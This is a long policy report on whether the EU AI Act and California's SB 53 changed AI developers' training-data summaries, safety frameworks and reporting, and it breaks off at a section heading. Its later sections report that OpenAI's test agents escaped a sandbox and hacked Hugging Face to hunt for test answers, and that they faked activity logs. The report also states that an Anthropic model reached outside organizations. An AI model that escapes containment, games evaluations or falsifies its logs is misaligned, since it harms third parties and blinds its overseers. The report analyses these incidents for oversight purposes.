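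The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the share of models with one barely changed. In August the lab knew of 59 models that either had a summary or needed one, and 66% of them had one. By December it knew of 126, and 63% had one. Both percentages are rough because the lab's lists are incomplete. For example, in August it named Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei among the Chinese companies with recent models, but none of them appears on either of its December lists.

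Anthropic's record shows the effect of the enforcement date most clearly. In December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed six Anthropic models without a summary. The earliest was Claude Opus 4.1, released three days after the duties began, and the latest were Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026. The lab had found summaries for Opus 4.7 and most later models. Anthropic evidently started publishing summaries as enforcement approached but did not add them for the six earlier models. It may believe it doesn't have to, if it regards those models as versions of ones it has already documented. The lab raises the same possibility about OpenAI, which published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

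### Vague answers to specific questions

Most of the new summaries are poor. In August, the average grade was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The template asks developers to list the websites they collected data from, but the lab found no company that did. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which of its many versions. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content, so a reader cannot tell whether it did. The lab concluded that most developers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations, which fits the definition of symbolic compliance well.

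The template is partly to blame. Maynard notes that its highest category for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Both Gemini 3 Pro and Hugging Face's small SmolLM3 model fall into that category. Developers state on the template whether they used a type of data but not how much, and nobody audits their answers.

Vagueness also makes financial sense, much as withholding bad audits did for New York employers. Suppose a candid summary adds a 2% chance of a €3 billion copyright claim against a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The candid summary then has an expected cost of €60 million, so it saves the company money only if it lowers the chance of the maximum €600 million fine by more than 10 percentage points. During the year without fines, that chance was zero. After August 2026, a vague summary may be the cheapest choice, since it gives copyright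 lawyers little evidence and makes a fine less likely than publishing nothing would. That could change if the AI Office penalizes summaries for being vague.

### Signatories and refusers compared

Companies that signed the Code did not publish earlier or better summaries than those that refused, which suggests that signing did not change what they did. By mid-2026, Meta, which had rejected the whole Code, had published a summary for its Muse Spark model, while Maynard still could not find one from Anthropic or Mistral, which had both signed. The grades also did not track whether a company had signed.

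| Developer | Code of Practice | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Signed | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Not signed | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | Signed | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Signed | C to C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Signed safety chapter only | C to C+ | C |
| Meta | Refused | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | D+ | D+ |

xAI specifically declined the chapter on transparency, yet its summaries are about as good as those of the companies that accepted it. Openness about data seems to depend much more on the kind of developer. Pleias and the Swiss initiative build open models and advertise their openness, whereas the large commercial developers all get mediocre grades regardless of what they signed.

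All 46 models on the lab's December list of missing summaries belong to companies that signed the Code, 14 of them to Google. This probably has more to do with where the researchers looked than with how signatories behave, and signatories also release a large share of the world's models.

### The safety rules are harder to check

Nobody outside the Commission can make a similar count for the safety duties. The public can see which companies signed the Code's safety chapter, but not how well they follow it. Each signatory sends its safety framework and a report on each of its most capable models to the AI Office, and has to publish summarized versions only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

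The signatures are weak evidence that developers changed what they do, because the largest ones already had safety policies. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it said the Code advanced principles it had long supported. xAI's partial signature also fits this pattern. It had published a draft safety framework in February 2025, and it accepted the chapter closest to that draft but refused the two that would have made it disclose more about its data. But Meta also had a safety framework by then and still refused to sign, so having a policy already was not enough to make signing attractive.

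The law leaves developers considerable discretion. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) writes that developers still partly define what counts as safe and what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and that they decide when to stop testing. Nothing requires them to disclose these as decisions. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that an open letter to European leaders makes a related complaint, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It would be hard to isolate the Act's effect, even by carefully comparing frameworks published before and after August 2025, because California's SB 53 began to require such documents in January 2026.

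### Models that Europe got late

A company can also respond to a law by keeping its product out of the market, as Google and Amazon did with face recognition in Texas. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports on a study that found developers had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced model releases in Europe compared with the United States. The study attributes this to data protection law, not the AI Act.

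Meta's best-known refusal has a similar explanation. In 2024 it said it would not release a new model that handled both images and text in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It objected mainly to uncertainty over whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' data. Data protection authorities could already fine companies, while the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

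During the year without fines, companies had little reason to withhold a model because of the AI Act. They could release it without a summary and face no immediate penalty, as OpenAI, Google and Mistral did. Companies have more reason to hesitate now because a model could be recalled, but no developer is known to have kept one out of Europe for that reason since August 2026.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

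Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on talking with developers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler describes its approach up to then as "very cooperative". His firm represents AI developers in dealings with the office, so he saw this first-hand, but he also has an interest in reassuring clients.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Some went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. A larger group of more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux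 développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the copyright questions went to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, and then a fine for not replying. The Commission can also test the model, order changes and finally fine the company for the underlying violation. This escalation resembles Harrington's watch list. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could partly make up for how little of the safety work outsiders can see.

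The requests may already have had some effect. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. None of the three had signed the Code, and the lab had found no summaries from them before enforcement began. The Commission has not named the companies it wrote to, so the connection is a guess based on the timing.

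Security incidents soon took up much of the AI Office's attention. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a recent Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and sent them formal requests. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their security and safety practices in response.

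By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fines under these rules. One obstacle is that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Another is that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. Uuk, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), relays both points from The New York Times, along with criticism from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Still, 40 people may be enough to watch a dozen or so leading developers closely.

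### Did the date change anything?

The known enforcement date probably made companies comply with some of the duties this year. For other duties, they probably signed up to what they were already doing and would have done without the Act.

The training-data summary was new to the large developers. They had become more secretive about their data as competition grew, and summaries could help people sue them. In January 2026 none of the six largest had published one, and by the first week of August all of them had. No competitor, customer or court is known to have forced them to publish then. Signing the Code had not been enough either, since the signatories among them released models for months without a summary. The EU's approaching power to fine them is by far the best explanation, but the compliance it produced was late, incomplete and mostly vague.

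The second reading is more convincing for the safety duties. The companies that signed the safety chapter had mostly written such policies before the Act required them. The Act may have made those policies harder to abandon, because a signatory that dropped its framework would now have to explain itself to a regulator. This could matter a good deal if competition makes safety work more expensive. So far there is no public evidence that any developer tested a model longer or delayed a release because of the Act.

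Open Future also suggested that the summaries were missing because each developer was waiting for someone else to publish first. A company that published a frank summary in 2025 would have given information to its competitors and opponents and received none in return. On this view, the enforcement date mattered partly because it reduced that disadvantage by giving all developers a reason to publish at the same time, even if the fines were uncertain.

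The deadline for older models, August 2, 2027, will provide a second test, this time with an enforcer that already has its powers. Microsoft has published summaries well before that deadline for models as old as Phi-1 and Phi-2, from 2023. But these are small research models of little commercial importance, so Microsoft had less to lose by describing them than other companies would by documenting the older models that made them famous.

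## California's SB 53: what frontier developers published and changed

California's attorney general could enforce SB 53 from the day it took effect, January 1, 2026, whereas the EU's duties applied for a year before anyone could fine a developer. Most of the companies SB 53 targets had already published the kind of safety policies it requires, so the useful comparison is between what they promised before and after the law.

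### Who the law covers and what it requires

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table follows the statute's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

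| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | Large developers | The public |
| Publish any material change to it, with a justification, within 30 days | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All, with more detail from large ones | The public |
| Summarize catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
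| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All | The same office, which publishes anonymized totals |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally | Large developers | The company |

A frontier AI framework is a developer's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

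Few events will qualify as critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury that follows the theft of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, though the law sets no fine for those that don't.

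Legislators made the bill less strict to meet opponents' concerns, cutting provisions that included independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million, and public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it, but in August 2026 asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

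### A law that each developer writes for itself

The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, and risks from internal use. But the law sets no standard for any of them. The Assembly committee says developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside evaluators but need not hire any.

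A separate clause gives the framework legal force by penalizing a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A company that promises an outside evaluation before each release breaks the law if it skips one, though a competitor that never made the promise can legally do so. Brookings, a think tank, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable accountability.

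This is an advantage in a field where the details of testing change every few months. The legislature doesn't need to know which tests are best, and a developer that finds a better one can adopt it without waiting for an amendment. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, and that mandatory transparency is the right place to start.

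A developer can also loosen its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording apparently allows it to relax a limit, release a model under the relaxed version, and publish the justification a few weeks later. A court might reject this reading, but none has ruled on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework.

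### Six developers before and after

The six best-known American developers all had a framework before 2026, and each published a new document between December 2025 and May 2026.

| Developer | Last version before the law | First document for the law or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 19, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 28, 2026 |
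| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 7, 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Revised version, February 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, December 30, 2025 |

The dates come from *Silent Revision* (2026) by Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. He collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may", for example, makes a commitment less binding.

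| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

These counts weight all commitments equally, whether a developer promises to stop training a dangerous model or to hold a meeting, so they are best read alongside the text of the commitments.

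**Anthropic** announced in December 2025 that its new compliance framework would cover SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It said the law ensured that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later it rewrote the voluntary policy. The old version had promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company's security measures, but the new one promises to delay development only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

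Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments. It also added sections on regular risk reports, external review of those reports, and a safety roadmap in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Four smaller revisions followed by July. The compliance framework changed three times over the same period, and two of those revisions altered the thresholds for more than one kind of risk.

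**OpenAI** made a similar split, but nearly five months after the law began. It presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The new document sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of control. OpenAI calls the tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except for risks from AI improving itself, and the document has no tiers for harmful manipulation.

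OpenAI's document says especially little about internal use. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. The document says OpenAI's processes apply to internal models "in some cases" and mentions only the risk of getting around oversight, which is hard to reconcile with the law's broader wording.

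**Google** strengthened more commitments than it weakened, which was unusual. But its previous revision, in September 2025, a week before the governor signed SB 53, had removed specifics. It replaced three named review councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also changed a danger threshold that had given twice the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example, and that now refers only to "historical rates".

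**Meta** added more than any other developer. It also changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and disclosed this in its change log. Under the old framework, Meta already planned to reduce the risk of such models to a moderate level, so its practice may have changed less than the new label suggests.

**Microsoft** used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so every twelve. Its change log attributes this to "regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU code require a review once a year. This is the clearest case of a law changing a framework, and the law made the commitment weaker. A legal minimum gives a company that does more a respectable reason to do less. (Microsoft may not have trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply, but it has signed the EU code.)

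**xAI** changed little in December 2025 except the title of its framework, which now nearly matches the term in the statute. It made a larger revision on June 30, 2026. Under the December version, xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. That limit was generous, but anyone could check it. Under the June version, xAI instead decides whether each risk is acceptable, allowing for a margin of safety.

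### How much of a revision companies explain

Zhu's main interest was whether a reader could learn about these changes from the company's own account of them, such as a change log or a blog post. For each revision, let M be the number of material changes, P the number that the account mentions only vaguely, and S the number it doesn't mention at all. He calculated two "silent revision rates":

strict rate = (S + P) / M

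lenient rate = S / M

Anthropic's February 2026 revision made 86 material changes. Its announcement omitted 27 of them and mentioned another 31 only vaguely. Counting only the omitted changes gives a lenient rate of 31%, and counting both groups gives a strict rate of 67% (58/86). One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Across the eight revisions that came with any account of what changed, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%.

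Zhu also reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, though weakenings make up just under half of all material changes when new commitments are included. Zhu found that companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%), but the gap nearly disappears under the lenient rate (33% against 30%). Companies therefore seem to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but to describe them more vaguely.

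Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round of coding, including for Anthropic's documents, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Codes from two other Claude models closely matched his on which commitments had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether a company had clearly announced a change. The counts of weakened commitments are therefore more reliable than the rates of silent revision.

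For five of its eight revisions, Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, which is more informative than a change log. It did not publish one for the largest revision. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. It had no legal duty to publish one before 2026, but if its June 2026 changes were material, SB 53 required it to publish a justification within 30 days, and Zhu found none. The law doesn't define "material", so xAI has some room to argue that the changes weren't, though replacing a numerical limit with a judgment call looks material by any ordinary standard.

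### What they would have published anyway

According to the law's preamble, the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. That voluntary promise, with its public deadline, led seven of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection to publish their first framework between February 3 and 17. None of the twelve has published its first one since, so SB 53 has not yet produced a framework from a developer that lacked one.

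This comparison is a little unfair to SB 53, because few large developers still lacked a framework by 2026. It would be fairer to look at duties that were not part of the Seoul promises, such as quarterly summaries of internal risks, incident reports with deadlines, an anonymous channel for staff, and published justifications for changes. If developers now do these things, the law probably deserves much of the credit.

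Outsiders can regularly observe only the last of them, and the law made no visible difference there. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for three revisions before 2026 and 67% for five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to conclude that explanations got worse, but they show no sign of improvement. xAI, the only developer that had explained nothing before the law took effect, had still explained nothing six months later.

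In Seoul, companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. SB 53 doesn't require this, so it didn't prevent Anthropic from narrowing its promise to pause.

Transparency reports are even weaker evidence of the law's effect, because a developer can satisfy the duty to publish one with a system card, the document about capabilities and testing that Anthropic and others already released with each new model. Companies were also extending their frameworks before 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several added sections in 2025 on manipulation, misaligned models, and models that copy themselves.

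Timing helps separate California's influence from Europe's. Anthropic and xAI published their new documents in the last two weeks of December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect and when no European deadline was near. California is surely the reason for those dates. Europe probably influenced xAI's June revision, which came a month before the European Commission could impose fines and uses the EU's term "systemic risk". OpenAI wrote one document for both laws, as it had hoped to when it asked California in August 2025 to treat companies that signed the EU code as complying with state law (OpenAI, 2025). For a developer already preparing a framework for the EU, SB 53 may have added little beyond a requirement to publish it.

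The smaller developers provide a rough control group. Cohere published its framework in 2025 and Magic in 2024, and neither has issued a new numbered version since. Both probably fall below at least one of the thresholds, so this fits with regulation having driven the revisions of 2026. But Amazon and Nvidia have ample revenue and haven't revised theirs either, while Naver, a South Korean company, has. Most of the companies that revised their frameworks also have the fastest-changing models, which would give them a reason to revise regardless of the law.

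### Do binding promises reward vague ones?

Critics of this kind of law object that if a company can be punished only for breaking promises it chose to make, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable" than that it exceeded a numerical limit, such as xAI's 50%.

The fine is too small to explain much of this. Even a 5% chance of paying the $1 million maximum has an expected cost of only $50,000, which gives a company with revenue of at least $500 million no reason to delete a number or to respect it. Other consequences provide stronger motives. Breaking a specific promise is embarrassing, and the promise can become evidence under other laws with larger penalties, as California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows. A specific limit can also be expensive if a company has to delay a release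 to stay within it.

There is also some evidence against the objection. Google removed its number before the law took effect. OpenAI also weakened a commitment before then, in April 2025, when it dropped a firm promise to enable access for outside researchers and governments, leaving only a discretionary clause. Before 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. If legal liability were the main cause of vague promises, that share should have risen. Competition and the growing difficulty of testing are probably at least as important. In early 2026 Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds, and that the necessary judgments were more subjective than it would like.

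Defenders of the law can reply that even a vague public text helps outsiders, because they can see it getting vaguer. For example, in May 2025, before the law, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company seemed to have dropped an early promise about its next level of safeguards. Anthropic didn't highlight the change in its version history, but discussed it in the redline linked from that page. The Midas Project, a watchdog, later used a framework's text to allege that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with a coding model.

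This reply works only while the old texts remain available. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosted them. Readers can see a list of what Anthropic says it changed, but they can't compare the versions. Anthropic designated this framework for SB 53, so a dispute about a model released in April would depend on a version that the public can no longer read there. The law doesn't require developers to keep old versions online. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers replaced a file without changing its version number. Two of the changes in those files were material, both in Meta's framework of early 2025.

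Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take very little effort, since developers already know what they edited. It would make it harder to change a commitment unnoticed, but a company could still weaken one openly, for example by replacing a number with an adjective.

Splitting commitments between legal and voluntary documents is probably the more important way to avoid being bound. A developer can keep its ambitious promises in a policy it calls voluntary and put cautious wording in the one it designates for compliance with the law. This may not work, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies seem to fit that description. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements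 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An attorney general could try either argument, but until one does, each company's lawyers will presumably rely on the "voluntary" label.

### What employees can report

SB 53 relies heavily on staff to report problems, since nobody outside a company can watch its tests. It bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company, but the law doesn't mention journalists.

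A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company, so this is the only part of the law that doesn't depend on the attorney general to enforce it. She has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

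The final text supports much of Winshell's complaint about the late amendments. The legislature removed contractors from coverage, although outside testers may see as much as the staff do. It also limited the new rights to people with safety jobs, so an engineer who builds the computing systems and notices something alarming is not covered.

An ordinary engineer does have some protection under older California law, which covers any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. Because SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, the older law also covers reports of those breaches. It doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. A vague framework therefore also limits what an ordinary engineer can safely report, because the company has promised less.

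It is unknown whether these provisions have changed anything inside the companies. In December 2025, four weeks before the law required an internal reporting channel, Anthropic issued a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It revised that policy in March 2026. The December date suggests that SB 53 influenced at least the company's written policies.

### Who checks

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November on putting the law into practice, describes a division of labor in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues think California still has to settle how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They also want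 the state to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, is more critical, pointing out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to start from news reports, tips from employees, or the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is right about what the statute now provides. The Office of Emergency Services can receive and review reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model, and legislators had cut the audits. Singer and colleagues describe what California could build at least as much as what it has. Several of them have inside knowledge of the subject, which brings expertise but also some closeness to the parties. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at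 Anthropic.

Anthropic (2026), which is itself regulated under SB 53, has proposed going further than the law. Its June plan would require developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to an agency with the authority to act on the results. The agency could ask developers why they had changed a threshold, a question that SB 53 leaves to researchers who have copies of the old text.

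The quarterly summaries of internal risk remain the part of SB 53 most likely to give the state new information. The law gives little detail on what they should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) addresses that question. Developers may set a different schedule if it is reasonable, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the state must publish yearly anonymized reports on critical safety incidents and on what covered employees have disclosed, but these don't have to cover the summaries. If the first report lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened or whether what happened fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

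## California's SB 53: the first alleged breach and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI

In early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. Within days the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the new law. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and in November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the attack. He used consumer and nuisance laws decades older than SB 53, and by early December he had not announced any penalty under SB 53.

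### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that at that level the framework requires special safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. Under SB 53, a large developer can now owe a penalty for not following its own framework, including by skipping a required safeguard.

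OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework as requiring the safeguards for high cyber risk alone. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had written that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded that the model lacked this ability.

The second condition is much harder to check. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the state could prove a breach only by showing that the model had an ability nobody can measure well, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

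OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model. That would have been easy, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework without anyone's approval. OpenAI could say it had always understood the rule this way and had nothing to change, but then it is odd that it had to spell out the second condition in a report on one model.

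No court has decided who benefits when a framework is ambiguous. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would help the Midas Project, but they also tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, which would help OpenAI. If judges also read frameworks narrowly, developers could protect themselves by writing unclear ones.

### What came of the accusation

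The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. In December, Bonta said that his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). If California's default one-year limit on suits for civil penalties applies, the state has until February 2027 to seek one over the Codex release.

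OpenAI's documents have changed since February, but the changes do not settle the dispute. The disputed promise comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI published a separate framework for SB 53, and it has since used the Preparedness Framework only for practices that go beyond the law. Anyone making the same accusation about a model released today would first have to show that the promise is still legally binding on OpenAI.

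Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. The episode also shows that candor can expose a company to accusations. OpenAI drew this one by announcing that its model had reached a high-risk level. A company that had tested less carefully, or set the threshold a little higher, would have given the Midas Project no grounds for its complaint.

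### An attack below the reporting threshold

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. The models escaped the test environment and reached the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers and broke in to look for them. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face said they accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

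Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Apart from deception by a model, an event counts as an incident under SB 53 only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk comes about. Nobody has suggested that either happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

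Deception is harder to rule out, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But SB 53 does not cover deception during a test designed to provoke it, and KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A stricter official might have disagreed, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than whether agents would falsify records. Even then, the state would have had to show that the faked logs materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

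A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to force AI companies to report all their security problems to the state. That is reasonable as a general rule, because an office that received a report about every stolen password would struggle to find the important ones. But hundreds of agents escaping from a test and attacking another company is not routine, and it is close to the loss of control that the law's supporters worried about.

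At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also said that none of the frontier companies had met the thresholds for an incident report when the legislature passed the law. A lack of incident reports would therefore be expected whether or not companies were complying. An attack that OpenAI did not have to report could still have involved a violation, for example if the company broke its own framework's rules for models used internally.

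State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. An auditor would have had the right to inspect OpenAI's test environment, but nobody can know whether they would have found the weakness in it.

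### How the facts came out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut it down, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests days later and disclosed its role. Staying quiet would have been risky by then, because Hugging Face had already gone public and was investigating. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, although SB 53 did not require them to.

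OpenAI also allowed METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. Much of the public detail comes from their report, published in late August. But OpenAI limited them to 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, even though it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Calvin told Mission Local that the report was good work but contained little about OpenAI's failures as an organization and did not establish what the company knew and when.

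Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI later acknowledged to the attorney general's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. OpenAI may have considered the rest too minor to mention, but outsiders can't judge whether they were minor without the details, which the state says OpenAI has refused to provide.

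### The state investigates, then sues

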